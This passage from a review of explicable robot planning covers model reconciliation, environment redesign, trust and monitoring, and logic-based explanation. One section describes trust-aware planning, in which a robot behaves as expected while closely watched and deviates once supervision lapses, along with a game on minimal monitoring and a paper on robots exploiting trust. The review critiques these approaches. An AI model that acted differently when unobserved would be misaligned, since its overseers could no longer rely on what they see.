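People may also care about the form of an explanation. The commanders received explanations as changes to a map, whereas participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) significantly preferred language explanations to other kinds. A map works well for showing a blocked corridor, but it can't show that tucking an arm lowers a robot's torso.

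The order of the information also matters. *Order Matters* (2020) describes a robot that learns from people's explanations which facts to give first, to reduce the listener's mental load. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, ten participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and asking for its plan. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. It listed its actions one at a time, and after each one the participants could choose among three possible goals or say they didn't know.

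When the robot listed its actions in the order it would carry them out, it began with uninformative ones, such as going to the central corridor. The most informative order began with the objects it would collect and the door it would use. With that order, participants identified the goal 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, about two actions. They needed to hear about half the plan to do as well when the robot listed it from the end, and almost all of it when the robot listed it from the beginning. These differences are large for a small sample (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014). However, the result only concerns how quickly people learn the goal. Someone who knows the goal may still wonder why the robot takes a detour to reach it.

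### Satisfaction and understanding

After the 12 maps, most commanders agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But most commanders had probably seen a mixture of explanations, so these ratings don't show which type they liked. The ratings also don't show that explanations caused the increase in trust, because nobody used a robot that gave none. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes an experiment that compares robots with different policies, including one that always conforms to people's expectations and one that never does.

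Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to whether an explanation is useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with help from an AI agent. Some received "actionable" explanations, which they could use to play better, and others received "placebic" ones, which sounded relevant but didn't help. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, but the actionable group scored significantly higher on the puzzles. The researchers conclude that people are content with any coherent explanation that seems relevant to the task.

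In the same experiment, satisfaction did not differ significantly between people who got placebic explanations and people who got none. The researchers suspect that reading the explanations annoyed some participants. To find out whether model reconciliation works, a designer should therefore test what people can do after an explanation, such as whether a newcomer told about Arm remembers to tuck the arm before driving Fetch.

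### What the samples and the maps leave out

The two groups in the damaged-building study were small and similar. The researchers recruited the explainers through an email to students in a university department. Of the 26 commanders who gave their gender, 22 were men. None of the commanders had the experience of a real rescue commander, who might know which questions to ask or have less time to ask them.

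The participants' maps also differed from the robot's only in which paths were clear. The researchers chose this setting because people can read a map without special training. They note that their algorithm treats every kind of update the same, but people may not, since some updates take more thought than others. The study did not test misunderstandings about what actions do or require, which is the kind Fetch's newcomer has.

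The researchers also gave the participants their maps, so the robot knew what each person was supposed to believe. In practice, it would have to estimate people's beliefs, as the earlier sections describe, and its explanations would sometimes correct beliefs they didn't hold.

### Working with a robot instead of watching it

In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), 14 people worked with a mobile robot under two planners. One planner chose the optimal plan, and the other chose plans that a person should be able to predict in full after seeing the first action. Participants preferred the more predictable robot and rated it more highly on every question about the collaboration. This is evidence for the benefits of predictability rather than explicability, since the robot's first action could still surprise people.

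*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot that carries a table out of a room with a person and decides whether to give way to them or try to persuade them. It is better for the robot to face the door, because its forward-facing sensor can then see the exit. The participants didn't know this, and the researchers set up the task so that turning the table the other way looked quicker. If the person and the robot turned in opposite directions, the table didn't move.

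The robot kept estimates of how likely the person was to change direction after such a clash and to follow a spoken instruction, and used them to decide whether to keep pushing, speak or give in. The better way of carrying the table was worth 20 points to the robot and the other way 15, but each step of delay reduced the reward by 10%. If winning the person over would take three more steps, the better way was worth only 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6, so the robot did better to give in at once.

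The researchers ran the task online with 151 people, who watched videos and clicked buttons to turn the table. They added the version with the more confident statement in a follow-up with 52 people:

| What the robot could say | People who changed to the better way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
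| An instruction to turn the table the other way | 100% |

The instruction worked significantly better than silence (p < 0.001) and the statement beginning "I think" (p = 0.003). That statement did not do significantly better than silence, and the more confident version did not do significantly better than the hesitant one. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness were equivalent for the instruction and silence, to within half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers could not show the same for the "I think" statement, and they conclude that it did not preserve trust. Several participants doubted the robot, and one said that "he thinks that he knows better than me".

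The researchers describe the instruction as telling people how to do the task and the other statements as telling them why. But "I know the best way" doesn't give a reason. It doesn't correct the person's model of the robot or let them check the claim. A model reconciliation explanation would be that the robot's sensor points forwards, so it can't see the door when it faces away. The researchers suggest testing a statement like this. One participant who had heard only the instruction guessed that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which is what such an explanation would have told them.

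## Can the environment be changed so that the robot's best plan is the expected one?

A robot that behaves as people expect may have to do extra work on every run, and one that explains its behavior instead has to do so again for each new person. Where a robot repeats a few jobs in the same place, as in a warehouse or a restaurant, changing the environment once may take less effort. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) present a way to decide whether such a change is worth making.

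Their example is a robot waiter that carries food from a kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't get through there and has to go round them. The owner could put up two barriers that visibly close the way between the tables, so that customers would expect the longer route.

The barriers don't affect the robot, because it could never use that gap. They change only M^R_h, since customers learn from seeing them what an explanation would have told them. The owner could also move the tables apart, which would change M^R and make the expected route possible.

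### The design problem

A design problem starts from the current layout and a list of possible modifications, each with its own cost. The designer may use any combination, so six modifications give 2^6 = 64 designs. A modification can change the starting state, the goal, the robot itself, or an action's preconditions, effects or cost.

The problem also includes the robot's tasks, the probability of each task, and the number of runs, T. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that in any layout the robot uses the most explicable plan, choosing the one with the lowest cost if several tie. They measure inexplicability as e raised to the power of the cost gap, or infinity if the plan looks impossible to the person. A fully expected plan scores 1, a plan with a gap of 2 scores about 7.4, and one with a gap of 4 scores about 54.6.

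The best design minimises

w_S · S · (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + w_D · D + w_P · T · P,

where S is the average inexplicability score over the tasks, D is the total cost of the modifications, P is the average cost of the robot's plans, and the three w's are weights. Without the last term, the designer could lock the robot in a cage. Its behaviour would hold no surprises, but it would never reach its goals.

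### Why repeated surprises count for less

The factor (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) discounts repeated surprises. Kulkarni and colleagues reason that odd behaviour surprises a person most the first time, and that the person may ignore it after enough repetitions. They assume a probability of 1 − γ that the person starts to ignore it at each run, so the first surprise counts in full, the second is weighted by γ, the third by γ², and so on.

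At γ = 0.9, ten runs count as about 6.5 surprises and 50 runs as about 9.9, and the total can never exceed 10. The robot's plan cost has no such limit, because a longer route takes the same effort on every run. The design cost doesn't depend on T, so there is no reason to put off a worthwhile redesign.

Because of this discount, a redesign that saves the robot work becomes more attractive with every run. A redesign that gives the robot more work in return for fewer surprises can be worthwhile over a few runs but not over many.

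Nobody measured γ for this paper, and a single value may not suit a real restaurant. Regular customers may get used to the robot, but a new customer is as surprised as the first one. The formula also leaves out any trust people lose in the robot while getting used to it.

### Finding the best design

The search has two loops, one over layouts and one over plans:

1. Start with the unaltered layout, then try every layout with one modification, then every layout with two, and so on.
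2. In each layout, find the robot's most explicable plan for every task.
3. Score the layout with the formula, and keep the best one.

For step 2, Kulkarni and colleagues use the combined model from expectation-aware planning, without its explanatory actions, and look for the plan with the lowest cost in M^R_h. This works because they assume every action costs 1 in both models. To save time, the search can skip any modification unrelated to the actions in the robot's best plans or the expected ones.

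They demonstrated the method on the restaurant, with six places where a barrier could go. The weights were 1 for inexplicability, 30 for design and 0.25 for plan cost, with γ at 0.9:

| Setting | Best design |
|---|---|
| Serve one booth once | No barriers |
| Serve either booth once, with equal probability | No barriers |
| Serve either booth, with equal probability, over ten runs | Two barriers |

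If each barrier has a cost of 1, two barriers add 60 to the score. For a single run, they are worth adding only if they lower the inexplicability score by more than 60. Over ten runs, a reduction of about 9.2 per run before discounting is enough, since 60/6.5 ≈ 9.2.

### Tests on standard planning problems

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the search on three standard planning domains, with 20 design problems in each and three equally likely tasks per problem. Here the design weight was 0.25. The table gives the average changes over ten runs:

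| Domain | What the person wrongly believes | What the design rules out | Inexplicability | Plan cost | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | The robot can pick up several blocks at once | Stacking a block without first picking it up from the table | −85% | +10% | −66% |
| Grid | The robot can move diagonally | Some diagonal moves | −59% | 0 | −59% |
| Driverlog | Loading a truck doesn't depend on where the driver is | Loading or unloading before the driver gets out | −39% | +15% | −7% |

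The search reached its 30-minute limit in Blocksworld and Grid, so those designs are only the best it had found by then. The paper reports a 94% fall in the total score for a single run in Grid, but the single-run figure it gives for the unaltered layout is the same as its ten-run total. The other numbers in that row imply a fall of about 59%. A few problems probably dominate the Grid averages, because the exponential turns a moderately large gap into a very large score.

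In practice, many of these designs would be new rules rather than physical changes. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the designer might tell the person about the rule, for instance that the robot can't move diagonally in certain places. This kind of redesign is hard to distinguish from model reconciliation.

In Driverlog, a redesign can stop being worthwhile as the number of runs grows. In one problem, the search chose modifications for a single run but none for 50 runs, under all four weights the researchers gave to inexplicability. The modifications made the driver get out more often, and over 50 runs this extra work outweighed the discounted surprises they prevented. The domain averages show a similar pattern. If the average ten-run design is kept fixed, it is worthwhile for up to about 25 runs, after which its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

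### When a barrier breaks even

Suppose a hotel robot delivers linen, and the staff expect it to cross the lobby because they think that route has a cost of 6. Carpet slows the robot there, so the true cost is 12. The staff know that the alternative, a service corridor, has a cost of 8. If the robot crosses the lobby to match their expectation, it wastes 4 units on every run. A barrier across the lobby would have a one-time cost of 60, and the staff would then expect the robot to use the corridor.

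With all the weights at 1, the barrier breaks even after 60/4 = 15 runs. This case uses the general formula because the method for finding plans assumes that the robot and the person agree on costs.

The robot could also use the corridor without a barrier and let people be surprised. The gap is 8 − 6 = 2, so each run scores 7.4 for inexplicability instead of 1, which is 6.4 too many. Kulkarni and colleagues' robot would not do this, because it always prefers the more explicable plan, but the comparison brings out the effect of the discount. The table gives the extra cost of each option at γ = 0.9:

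| Runs | Barrier | Cross the lobby every time | Use the corridor and surprise people | The same, without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 41.6 | 63.9 |
| 15 | 60 | 60 | 50.7 | 95.8 |
| 27 | 60 | 108 | 60.2 | 172.5 |
| 50 | 60 | 200 | 63.6 | 319.5 |

Without the discount, the barrier is better than surprising people once the robot has run ten times. With the discount, it takes 27 runs, and a barrier that cost 64 or more would never be better. If ten guests each saw the robot once, none would have time to get used to it, so the discount would not apply and the barrier would be better from the tenth guest.

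A designer can weigh explaining against the barrier in the same way. If telling each new staff member about the carpet has a cost of 2, the barrier breaks even at the 30th person. Kulkarni and colleagues mention this trade-off but leave it to future work, because analysing it requires a model of how people's beliefs change after each explanation.

### People use the space too

The formula has no term for the inconvenience to people. A barrier across the lobby also stops staff and guests from walking there. If they have to walk 5 extra units in total for every run the robot makes, the barrier wastes more than the 4 units it saves, no matter how many runs there are. A designer could add the inconvenience to the price of the barrier, but that price is counted only once, while the inconvenience recurs with every run.

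A design that helps with one task can also hinder another. Suppose the hotel robot sometimes delivers to the lobby itself, and the barrier adds 10 units to each of those runs. If a fifth of all runs go to the lobby, the average saving falls to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units, and the barrier needs 50 runs to break even. If more than about 29% do, the barrier never breaks even. The task probabilities matter as much as the cost of the barrier, and they may change after the owner has built it.

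Kulkarni and colleagues accept that one design may not suit every task. For example, wheels help a robot on a flat floor but not on stairs. The researchers suggest using a design that helps with some tasks and explicable planning for the rest.

### The designer's picture of the person

The method takes M^R_h as given. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that developers usually have a generic model of the user, which they can learn from earlier interactions. If that model is wrong, the design may address a problem that doesn't exist. For example, the two barriers wouldn't help in a restaurant whose customers already knew that the robot couldn't fit between the tables.

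Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, found evidence from human participants that the assumed model matters. They studied goal recognition design, a related problem that involves altering a space so that an observer can tell sooner where someone is going. In their study, a program observed people's moves. They first had 200 online workers find their way through 6 × 6 grids. A model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 71% of the moves of workers whose data was not used in training, while a model trained on other workers' moves predicted 84%.

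They then gave another 200 workers one of four versions of 30 grids, either unaltered or altered by one of three methods. Their own method, combined with the trained model, produced the layouts that made people's goals easiest to infer. It worked less well when it assumed shortest paths. Designing an environment to make a robot explicable is a harder version of this problem, because people's expectations of a robot are harder to record than their moves.

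### Whose purpose the layout serves

A designer can also arrange a space for reasons its users don't share. In *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025), participants chose routes for a robot through spaces containing advertisements, each of which took them a few extra seconds to view. The researchers, acting as the designer, had placed the advertisements and boxes and limited the robot so that its best route went past the advertisements. Of the three groups of 40 participants, one received no explanation, one learned why the route suited the robot, and one also learned what the designer wanted.

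When there were two routes, the group that heard only about the robot chose the one without advertisements 55.8% of the time. The group that also heard about the designer chose it 18.3% of the time (p < 0.001), and trusted the designer more. The researchers suspect that some participants took the designer's aim as an instruction, and that a few seconds were not enough to make them resist it.

The result shows that disclosing a designer's purpose may not protect users from it, though not that people approve of such layouts. In the restaurant, customers and owner both benefit if the robot's route makes sense, but the owner could use the same kind of search to arrange the tables for any goal.

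### Tests with people

Kulkarni and colleagues tested their designs only in simulation. Verma and colleagues came closer to asking people about such designs in their 2024 study of GPT-4, in which 20 participants read a description of a 3 × 3 grid and judged whether its layout was designed for explicable behaviour. Eleven answered correctly, about as many as would be expected from guessing, and 14 picked the right reason from a list.

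The participants also largely agreed with GPT-4's answer, rating it 4.35 out of 5 on average. GPT-4 had said the layout was not explicable because the robot could take several routes, which made its path hard to predict. But having several equally good routes only makes a robot less predictable; it doesn't make the robot less explicable. People who confuse the two may have trouble judging a layout from a written definition. The study also didn't measure whether any layout made a robot less surprising.

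The best evidence that rearranging a real space can help comes from the reverse situation, where a robot has to predict a person's actions. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that rearranges a shared workspace before the job starts and adds virtual barriers, which the person sees through an augmented-reality headset. A search chooses the layout in which the person's movements should reveal their goal soonest.

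Twelve people then built a pattern of cubes with a robot arm. When the robot's model had seen less than half of a person's movement, it predicted which cube they were reaching for significantly better with both the rearranged cubes and the virtual barriers than in the ordinary layout. With these changes, it also needed less training data, reaching about 90% accuracy with half of the available data. In an online cooking game with 20 people, the model generally predicted at least as well in the clearest layout as in the others, except when it had seen 30% of a movement.

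Virtual barriers are easy to move between tasks, which would remove some of the objections to solid ones, but everyone would need a headset to see them. The researchers did not test whether complicated layouts are tiring to work in, and they don't know whether people would keep moving in the clearer way once the barriers were gone. A similar question for robots is whether customers who have seen a robot waiter go round the tables for a month still need the barriers to expect that route.

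## How does trust change when a robot may depart from expectations?

A robot that always does what people expect incurs extra plan cost on every run. The hotel robot wasted 4 units each time it crossed the carpeted lobby. After enough uneventful deliveries, the staff may stop checking which way it goes, and then it could use the service corridor without surprising anyone.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) treats managing trust as a planning problem. The robot does what its supervisor expects while the supervisor is watching closely, then switches to more efficient but less expected plans once the supervisor trusts it enough to look away.

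*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) had already built trust into a robot's planning. The robot inferred a person's trust while the two cleared a table, and it could start with plastic bottles and leave the wine glass until the person trusted it more. The experiments suggested that maximising trust does not by itself improve a team's performance. Zahedi and Sreedharan point out that most such trust models recorded only whether the robot succeeded, whereas theirs also accounts for whether its plan made sense to the person.

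### A model of trust and supervision

The supervisor gives the robot one task after another and, each time, either watches it or does something else. Trust has several levels. At level i the supervisor watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. A supervisor who sees an unexpected plan can stop the robot, and does so earlier when trust is low.

For each task, the robot chooses among an explicable plan (one that is optimal in M^R_h, if necessary after an explanation), its own optimal plan without any explanation, and a compromise between them. An explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. The effect of any other plan depends on the supervisor:

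| What the supervisor does | Probability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't watch | 1 − ω(i) | Rises one level |
| Watches and tolerates the plan | ω(i) · p | Stays the same |
| Watches and loses confidence | ω(i) · (1 − p) | Falls one level |

Here p is higher for more explicable plans. Trust rises in the first row because the supervisor learns only that the robot reached its goal.

The expected cost of an inexplicable plan π is

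(1 − ω(i)) · C(π, M^R) + ω(i) · C_watched,

where C_watched is the cost of the robot's work before the supervisor stops it, plus a penalty for the unfinished job. The robot then looks for the policy, meaning a choice of plan type for each trust level, with the lowest expected total cost over all future tasks. A discount factor γ makes each task count γ times as much as the one before it.

### An example with two levels

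Suppose the supervisor watches 60% of tasks when trust is low and 20% when it is high. The explicable plan costs 10. The robot's optimal plan costs 4 if the supervisor isn't watching. If the supervisor is watching, they stop the robot after 2 units of work, and a penalty of 10 brings the total cost to 12. Trust then falls, or stays low if it was already low.

The expected cost of the optimal plan is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8 at low trust and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 at high trust. A robot that considered only the next task would therefore never conform. But at low trust, conforming always raises trust, while the optimal plan raises it only 40% of the time.

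Let V_L and V_H be the total future costs, starting from low and high trust, of a robot that conforms at low trust and uses its optimal plan at high trust. With γ = 0.9,

V_L = 10 + 0.9 · V_H

V_H = 5.6 + 0.9 · (0.8 · V_H + 0.2 · V_L),

which gives V_H ≈ 62.7 and V_L ≈ 66.4. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones:

| Policy | Total cost, starting from low trust | Long-run average per task |
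|---|---|---|
| Always conform | 100 | 10 |
| Always use the optimal plan | 70 | 6.7 |
| Conform at low trust, use the optimal plan at high trust | 66.4 | 6.3 |

The robot accepts an extra cost of 1.2 at low trust to reach high trust sooner. It goes back to conforming whenever the supervisor catches it, which happens in about one task in six. If γ is below 0.5, future tasks count for too little to justify the extra cost, so the robot uses its optimal plan from the start.

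Zahedi and Sreedharan used four levels of trust. In most of the settings they tried, the best policy was to conform to expectations at the lower two levels and use the optimal plan at the upper two. In a version of the Mars rover problem, the rover conformed at all but the highest level, because the Martian would think the rover's optimal plans were impossible. The expected total cost was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always conformed.

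### The study of trust-aware planning

To test the policy, Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants saw a map that differed from the robot's. In each round they could either watch the robot, and stop it if they chose, or earn extra points by labelling images. They lost points if the robot failed. After each round they answered four questions about their trust, and their answers determined the robot's next task.

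In the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for a robot that chose randomly between explicable and optimal plans (p = 0.032), and 0.39 for one that always used its optimal plan (p = 0.0008). Trust grew faster with a robot that always conformed than with the trust-aware robot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.149). The average cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the robot that always conformed.

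Most of that saving comes from a single task:

| Trust level | Cost of the explicable plan | Cost of the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 (highest) | 500 | 19 |

A robot that always conformed to expectations incurred a cost of 500 every time it was at the highest level of trust. If the task at that level had been more ordinary, the robot's cost would still have been higher than that of the trust-aware robot, but by much less.

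The researchers also excluded everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of its behaviour. Judging from the reported tests, this removed between a quarter and a third of the people in each comparison. The trust results therefore describe people who kept checking, and may leave out some of those who were quickest to trust the robot.

The data support the idea that people watch less as trust grows. The estimated probability of watching was 72% at the lowest level of trust and fell to 64%, 52% and 23% at successively higher levels. But the link is weak, since *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023) reports a correlation of only −0.21 between trust and watching among 62 people. Trust therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether people watched, although the model assumes that trust determines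 how often they watch.

### How often should the supervisor watch?

The supervisor has the opposite problem of deciding how little they can watch the robot without it taking advantage. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) models this as a game in which a robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips, or save effort by carrying both on one tray, where the coffee might spill. Half of the possible supervisors would object to the single tray, and the robot doesn't know which kind it has. The robot saves effort where it can because it may have other people to serve, not out of malice.

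If the supervisor would object to the robot using one tray, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the supervisor always checks, the robot makes two trips and the checking is wasted. If the supervisor never checks, the robot uses one tray and the supervisor would have done better to check. Sengupta and colleagues therefore look for the "trust boundary", the least monitoring that makes two trips the better option for the robot.

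In their example, two trips cost the robot 17.8, including the effort of planning. The single tray costs 13.54 if nobody is watching and 26.54 if the supervisor stops the robot partway. If the supervisor watches with probability m, the robot makes two trips when

13.54 + 13m > 17.8,

so m must be above about 0.33, or 20 minutes in every hour. The supervisor could instead read the robot's plan before it starts. Rejecting a plan costs the robot less than stopping it partway, so the supervisor has to check more often, about 43% of the time. But reading a plan costs the supervisor 0.95 and watching two trips costs 8, so checking plans is much the cheaper way to keep the robot honest.

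These figures assume that the supervisor would object. If the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, as in the example, being watched deters it half as much. The condition becomes 13.54 + 6.5m > 17.8, so the supervisor has to watch about 66% of the time.

People don't easily judge how much they need to watch a robot. Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between watching the robot and marking exam papers for pay. On the first of five trials, 18 watched more than they needed to, nine watched too little and five were close to the optimum. Advice helped in a later study that Zahedi describes. Thirteen people were told the minimum number of steps to watch, and by the last round their choices were statistically equivalent to it. The choices of 13 others, who had no advice, still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.004).

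### Does trust earned by conforming carry over?

In the game, the supervisor watches just enough to keep the robot on the safe plan, whereas in trust-aware planning the robot behaves as expected until the supervisor stops watching, and then follows a different plan. The obvious objection is that the supervisor's evidence comes from plans other than the one the robot later follows. Suppose the hotel staff stop checking the robot because it has crossed the lobby safely fifty times. If the night shift stacks glassware in the service corridor, those fifty crossings are no evidence that the robot can get past it.

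*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) describes a situation in which people assume that a robot's actions are rational and learn from them. A robot that knows this can better achieve its own objective by departing from the behavior people expect and using their trust to influence them.

Zahedi and Sreedharan reply that they assume the robot's model is correct. If so, the unexpected plan works, and the supervisor is right to trust the robot to finish the job. Where the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a small chance that an unwatched plan fails, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves. This covers only the failures that someone thought to include, so if M^R leaves out the glassware, the robot has no basis for assigning a probability to a failure involving it.

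Whether trust is appropriate depends on what the person trusts the robot to do. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines trust relative to a "contract", a particular standard that the person expects the robot to meet. Trust is appropriate when the person's estimate of the robot's chance of meeting the standard equals the real chance. By this definition, the trust-aware policy can justify the hotel staff's trust that the robot will deliver the linen, but not trust that it will stay out of the corridor.

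The robot could also earn trust by explaining its plan. The 2021 model treats an explained plan as just as good for trust as one the person expected, and leaves open whether people do. Explaining has an advantage that the model omits, because once the staff know that carpet slows the robot, they expect it to use the corridor and can warn it about the glassware. An experiment in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) also gives some reason to prefer explaining. A robot's predictability significantly affected people's trust in its performance but not their moral trust in it, whereas how well it explained itself affected both.

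### Recent evidence on broken expectations

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a robot that departs from expectations for a good reason. In a firefighting game, 38 people worked with a robot that halfway through declined to help with a fire, because it was leading someone out of the building. Half of the participants saw only "I'm busy", and the other half were told about the evacuation. They rated their trust from 1 to 10:

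| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did not prevent the drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely with it and only partly without it (p = 0.026 for the difference at the end). A longer questionnaire given before and after the game showed much less benefit. Scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 without it. These falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the second was significant.

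In the trust-aware model, every explicable plan raises trust by a level. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found a slower gain. They fitted a model with two trust levels to the choices of 16 people, who decided in each of 60 trials whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it. A successful delivery moved people from low to high trust with a probability of only 0.21. After a failure, the effect depended on what the robot told them:

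| Robot's message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial that it made a mistake | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation, with the remedy | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The researchers advise against false denials. The sample is small, and using a robot with a different name in each trial may have slowed the growth of trust.

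The slower rate can change which policy is better. In the two-level example, suppose that a success at low trust, whether expected or unwatched, raises trust with a probability of 0.21 instead of 1. The total cost from low trust is then 82.3 for the robot that conforms first and 81.2 for the one that always uses its optimal plan, so conforming early no longer lowers the total cost. Whether it does depends on how quickly good behaviour raises trust, and the 2021 paper assumed that rate rather than measuring it.

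Trust is harder to restore after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to give the robot another task after repeated errors, even just two. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three violations.

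Trust doesn't always rise when a robot succeeds and fall when it fails. Two experiments used industrial robots with displayed eyes that looked towards the robot's next target. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, trust fell after a misleading cue and recovered when the robot was reliable again. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell during a block of trials without errors (p = 0.018) and rose after the robot failed (p = 0.008). A model that raises trust after every expected success cannot reproduce this result.

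## Can reconciliation run both ways, and can it be done in logic?

Most of the methods so far treat any difference between the two models as the person's mistake. But a robot that wrongly registers a drawer as open will give an internally consistent reason for not opening it, and a trusting user may believe it.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* lists three assumptions behind the basic method: the robot's model is correct, the robot has access to the person's model, and both models are certain. Researchers have relaxed each assumption, but seldom all at once. Without the first, either model could be wrong where the two differ, so the robot needs a way to decide whether to correct the person's model or its own.

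### Two knowledge bases

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) describe a version of reconciliation that replaces the two planning models with knowledge bases, which are sets of formulas in logic. A knowledge base entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the formulas are true. The robot's knowledge base, KB_R, entails the conclusion and the human's, KB_h, does not. An explanation consists of formulas E⁺ to add from KB_R and formulas E⁻ to retract from KB_h, chosen so that

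(KB_h ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻ entails the conclusion.

In the damaged building, the robot might hold three formulas: there is an opening in the wall, an opening lets the robot into the room, and an opening lets dust out. The commander believes that there is no opening, but agrees that an opening would let the robot in. To explain why it can get in, the robot adds "there is an opening" to the commander's beliefs and retracts "there is no opening". It leaves out the formula about dust. Without the retraction, the commander's beliefs would be contradictory, and a contradictory set of formulas entails every conclusion.

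Plans fit this scheme if the knowledge base has a separate variable for each action and fact at each time step. When all actions cost the same, a plan with n steps is optimal if it works and the knowledge base entails that no plan reaches the goal in fewer than n steps. Fetch's plan takes four steps, but the newcomer's knowledge base allows a three-step plan until they learn that moving requires a tucked arm. The smallest explanation of this kind corresponds to the minimally complete explanation in the planning version. Logic can also explain, for example, why a fact was true at a particular moment.

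### Hitting sets

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* finds the smallest set of additions by assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for the contradiction that follows. The paper traces the method on abstract formulas, which could describe the robot's way into a room:

| Label | Formula | Who believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways | The robot enters by the opening or by the corridor | Robot |
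| Stairs | If it enters by the corridor, it climbs stairs | Robot |
| Climb | It doesn't climb stairs | Robot and commander |
| Lock | If it enters by the corridor, it unlocks a door | Robot |
| Key | It doesn't unlock doors | Robot |

The conclusion is that the robot enters by the opening. The method relies on correction sets. A correction set is a set of the robot's formulas that, if the robot dropped them all, would remove the contradiction, and that contains no formula it could keep. Every explanation must include at least one formula from each correction set, or in other words "hit" it. The search goes as follows:

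1. The robot adds nothing. The commander's knowledge doesn't entail the conclusion. If the robot dropped Stairs and Lock, it could enter by the corridor without contradicting anything else, so {Stairs, Lock} is a correction set.
2. The robot tries Stairs. This isn't enough, because the commander doesn't know that there are only two ways in. {Ways} is another correction set.
3. The robot tries Ways and Stairs, the smallest choice that hits both sets. Together with Climb, these entail the conclusion, so the search stops.

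The explanation is minimal because no smaller set hits every correction set. Ways and Lock would also hit both correction sets, but the test would fail because the commander doesn't know about Key. The search would then find another correction set. So the method builds the explanation on something the commander already knows.

If the two knowledge bases contradict each other, the method first deletes a minimal set of conflicting formulas from KB_h. This step assumes that the robot is right. In the wall example, deleting the robot's "there is an opening" would also remove the contradiction, so a two-way version would need evidence about the wall to decide which formula to delete.

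The researchers compared the hitting-set method with the 2017 planning search on 12 problems about blocks, parcels and rovers, with a limit of 1,500 seconds:

| What they removed from the person's model | Planning search (seconds) | Hitting sets (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One precondition per action | 0.4–18 | 0.05–4 |
| One precondition and one effect per action | 1–141 | 0.1–125 |
| Several preconditions and effects per action | Over 1,500 on every problem | 0.2–136.5 |
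| All preconditions | 129.5–356 | 0.2–145 |

In these tests, the hitting-set method never took more than six seconds on the parcel and rover problems. The slow cases were all blocks problems, one of which took 125 seconds, compared with 9.5 for the planning search. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues report that the logical approach is faster when explanations are long or plans are short.

The same program also handled problems outside planning. For one of them, the smallest explanation had 708 formulas, which is too many for a person to follow. Finding the smallest explanation quickly therefore doesn't guarantee that people can use it.

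### Rules with exceptions

In ordinary logic, learning something new never undoes a conclusion. Answer set programming, another form of logic, allows rules with exceptions, such as "the robot can use the corridor unless there is reason to think it is blocked", so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

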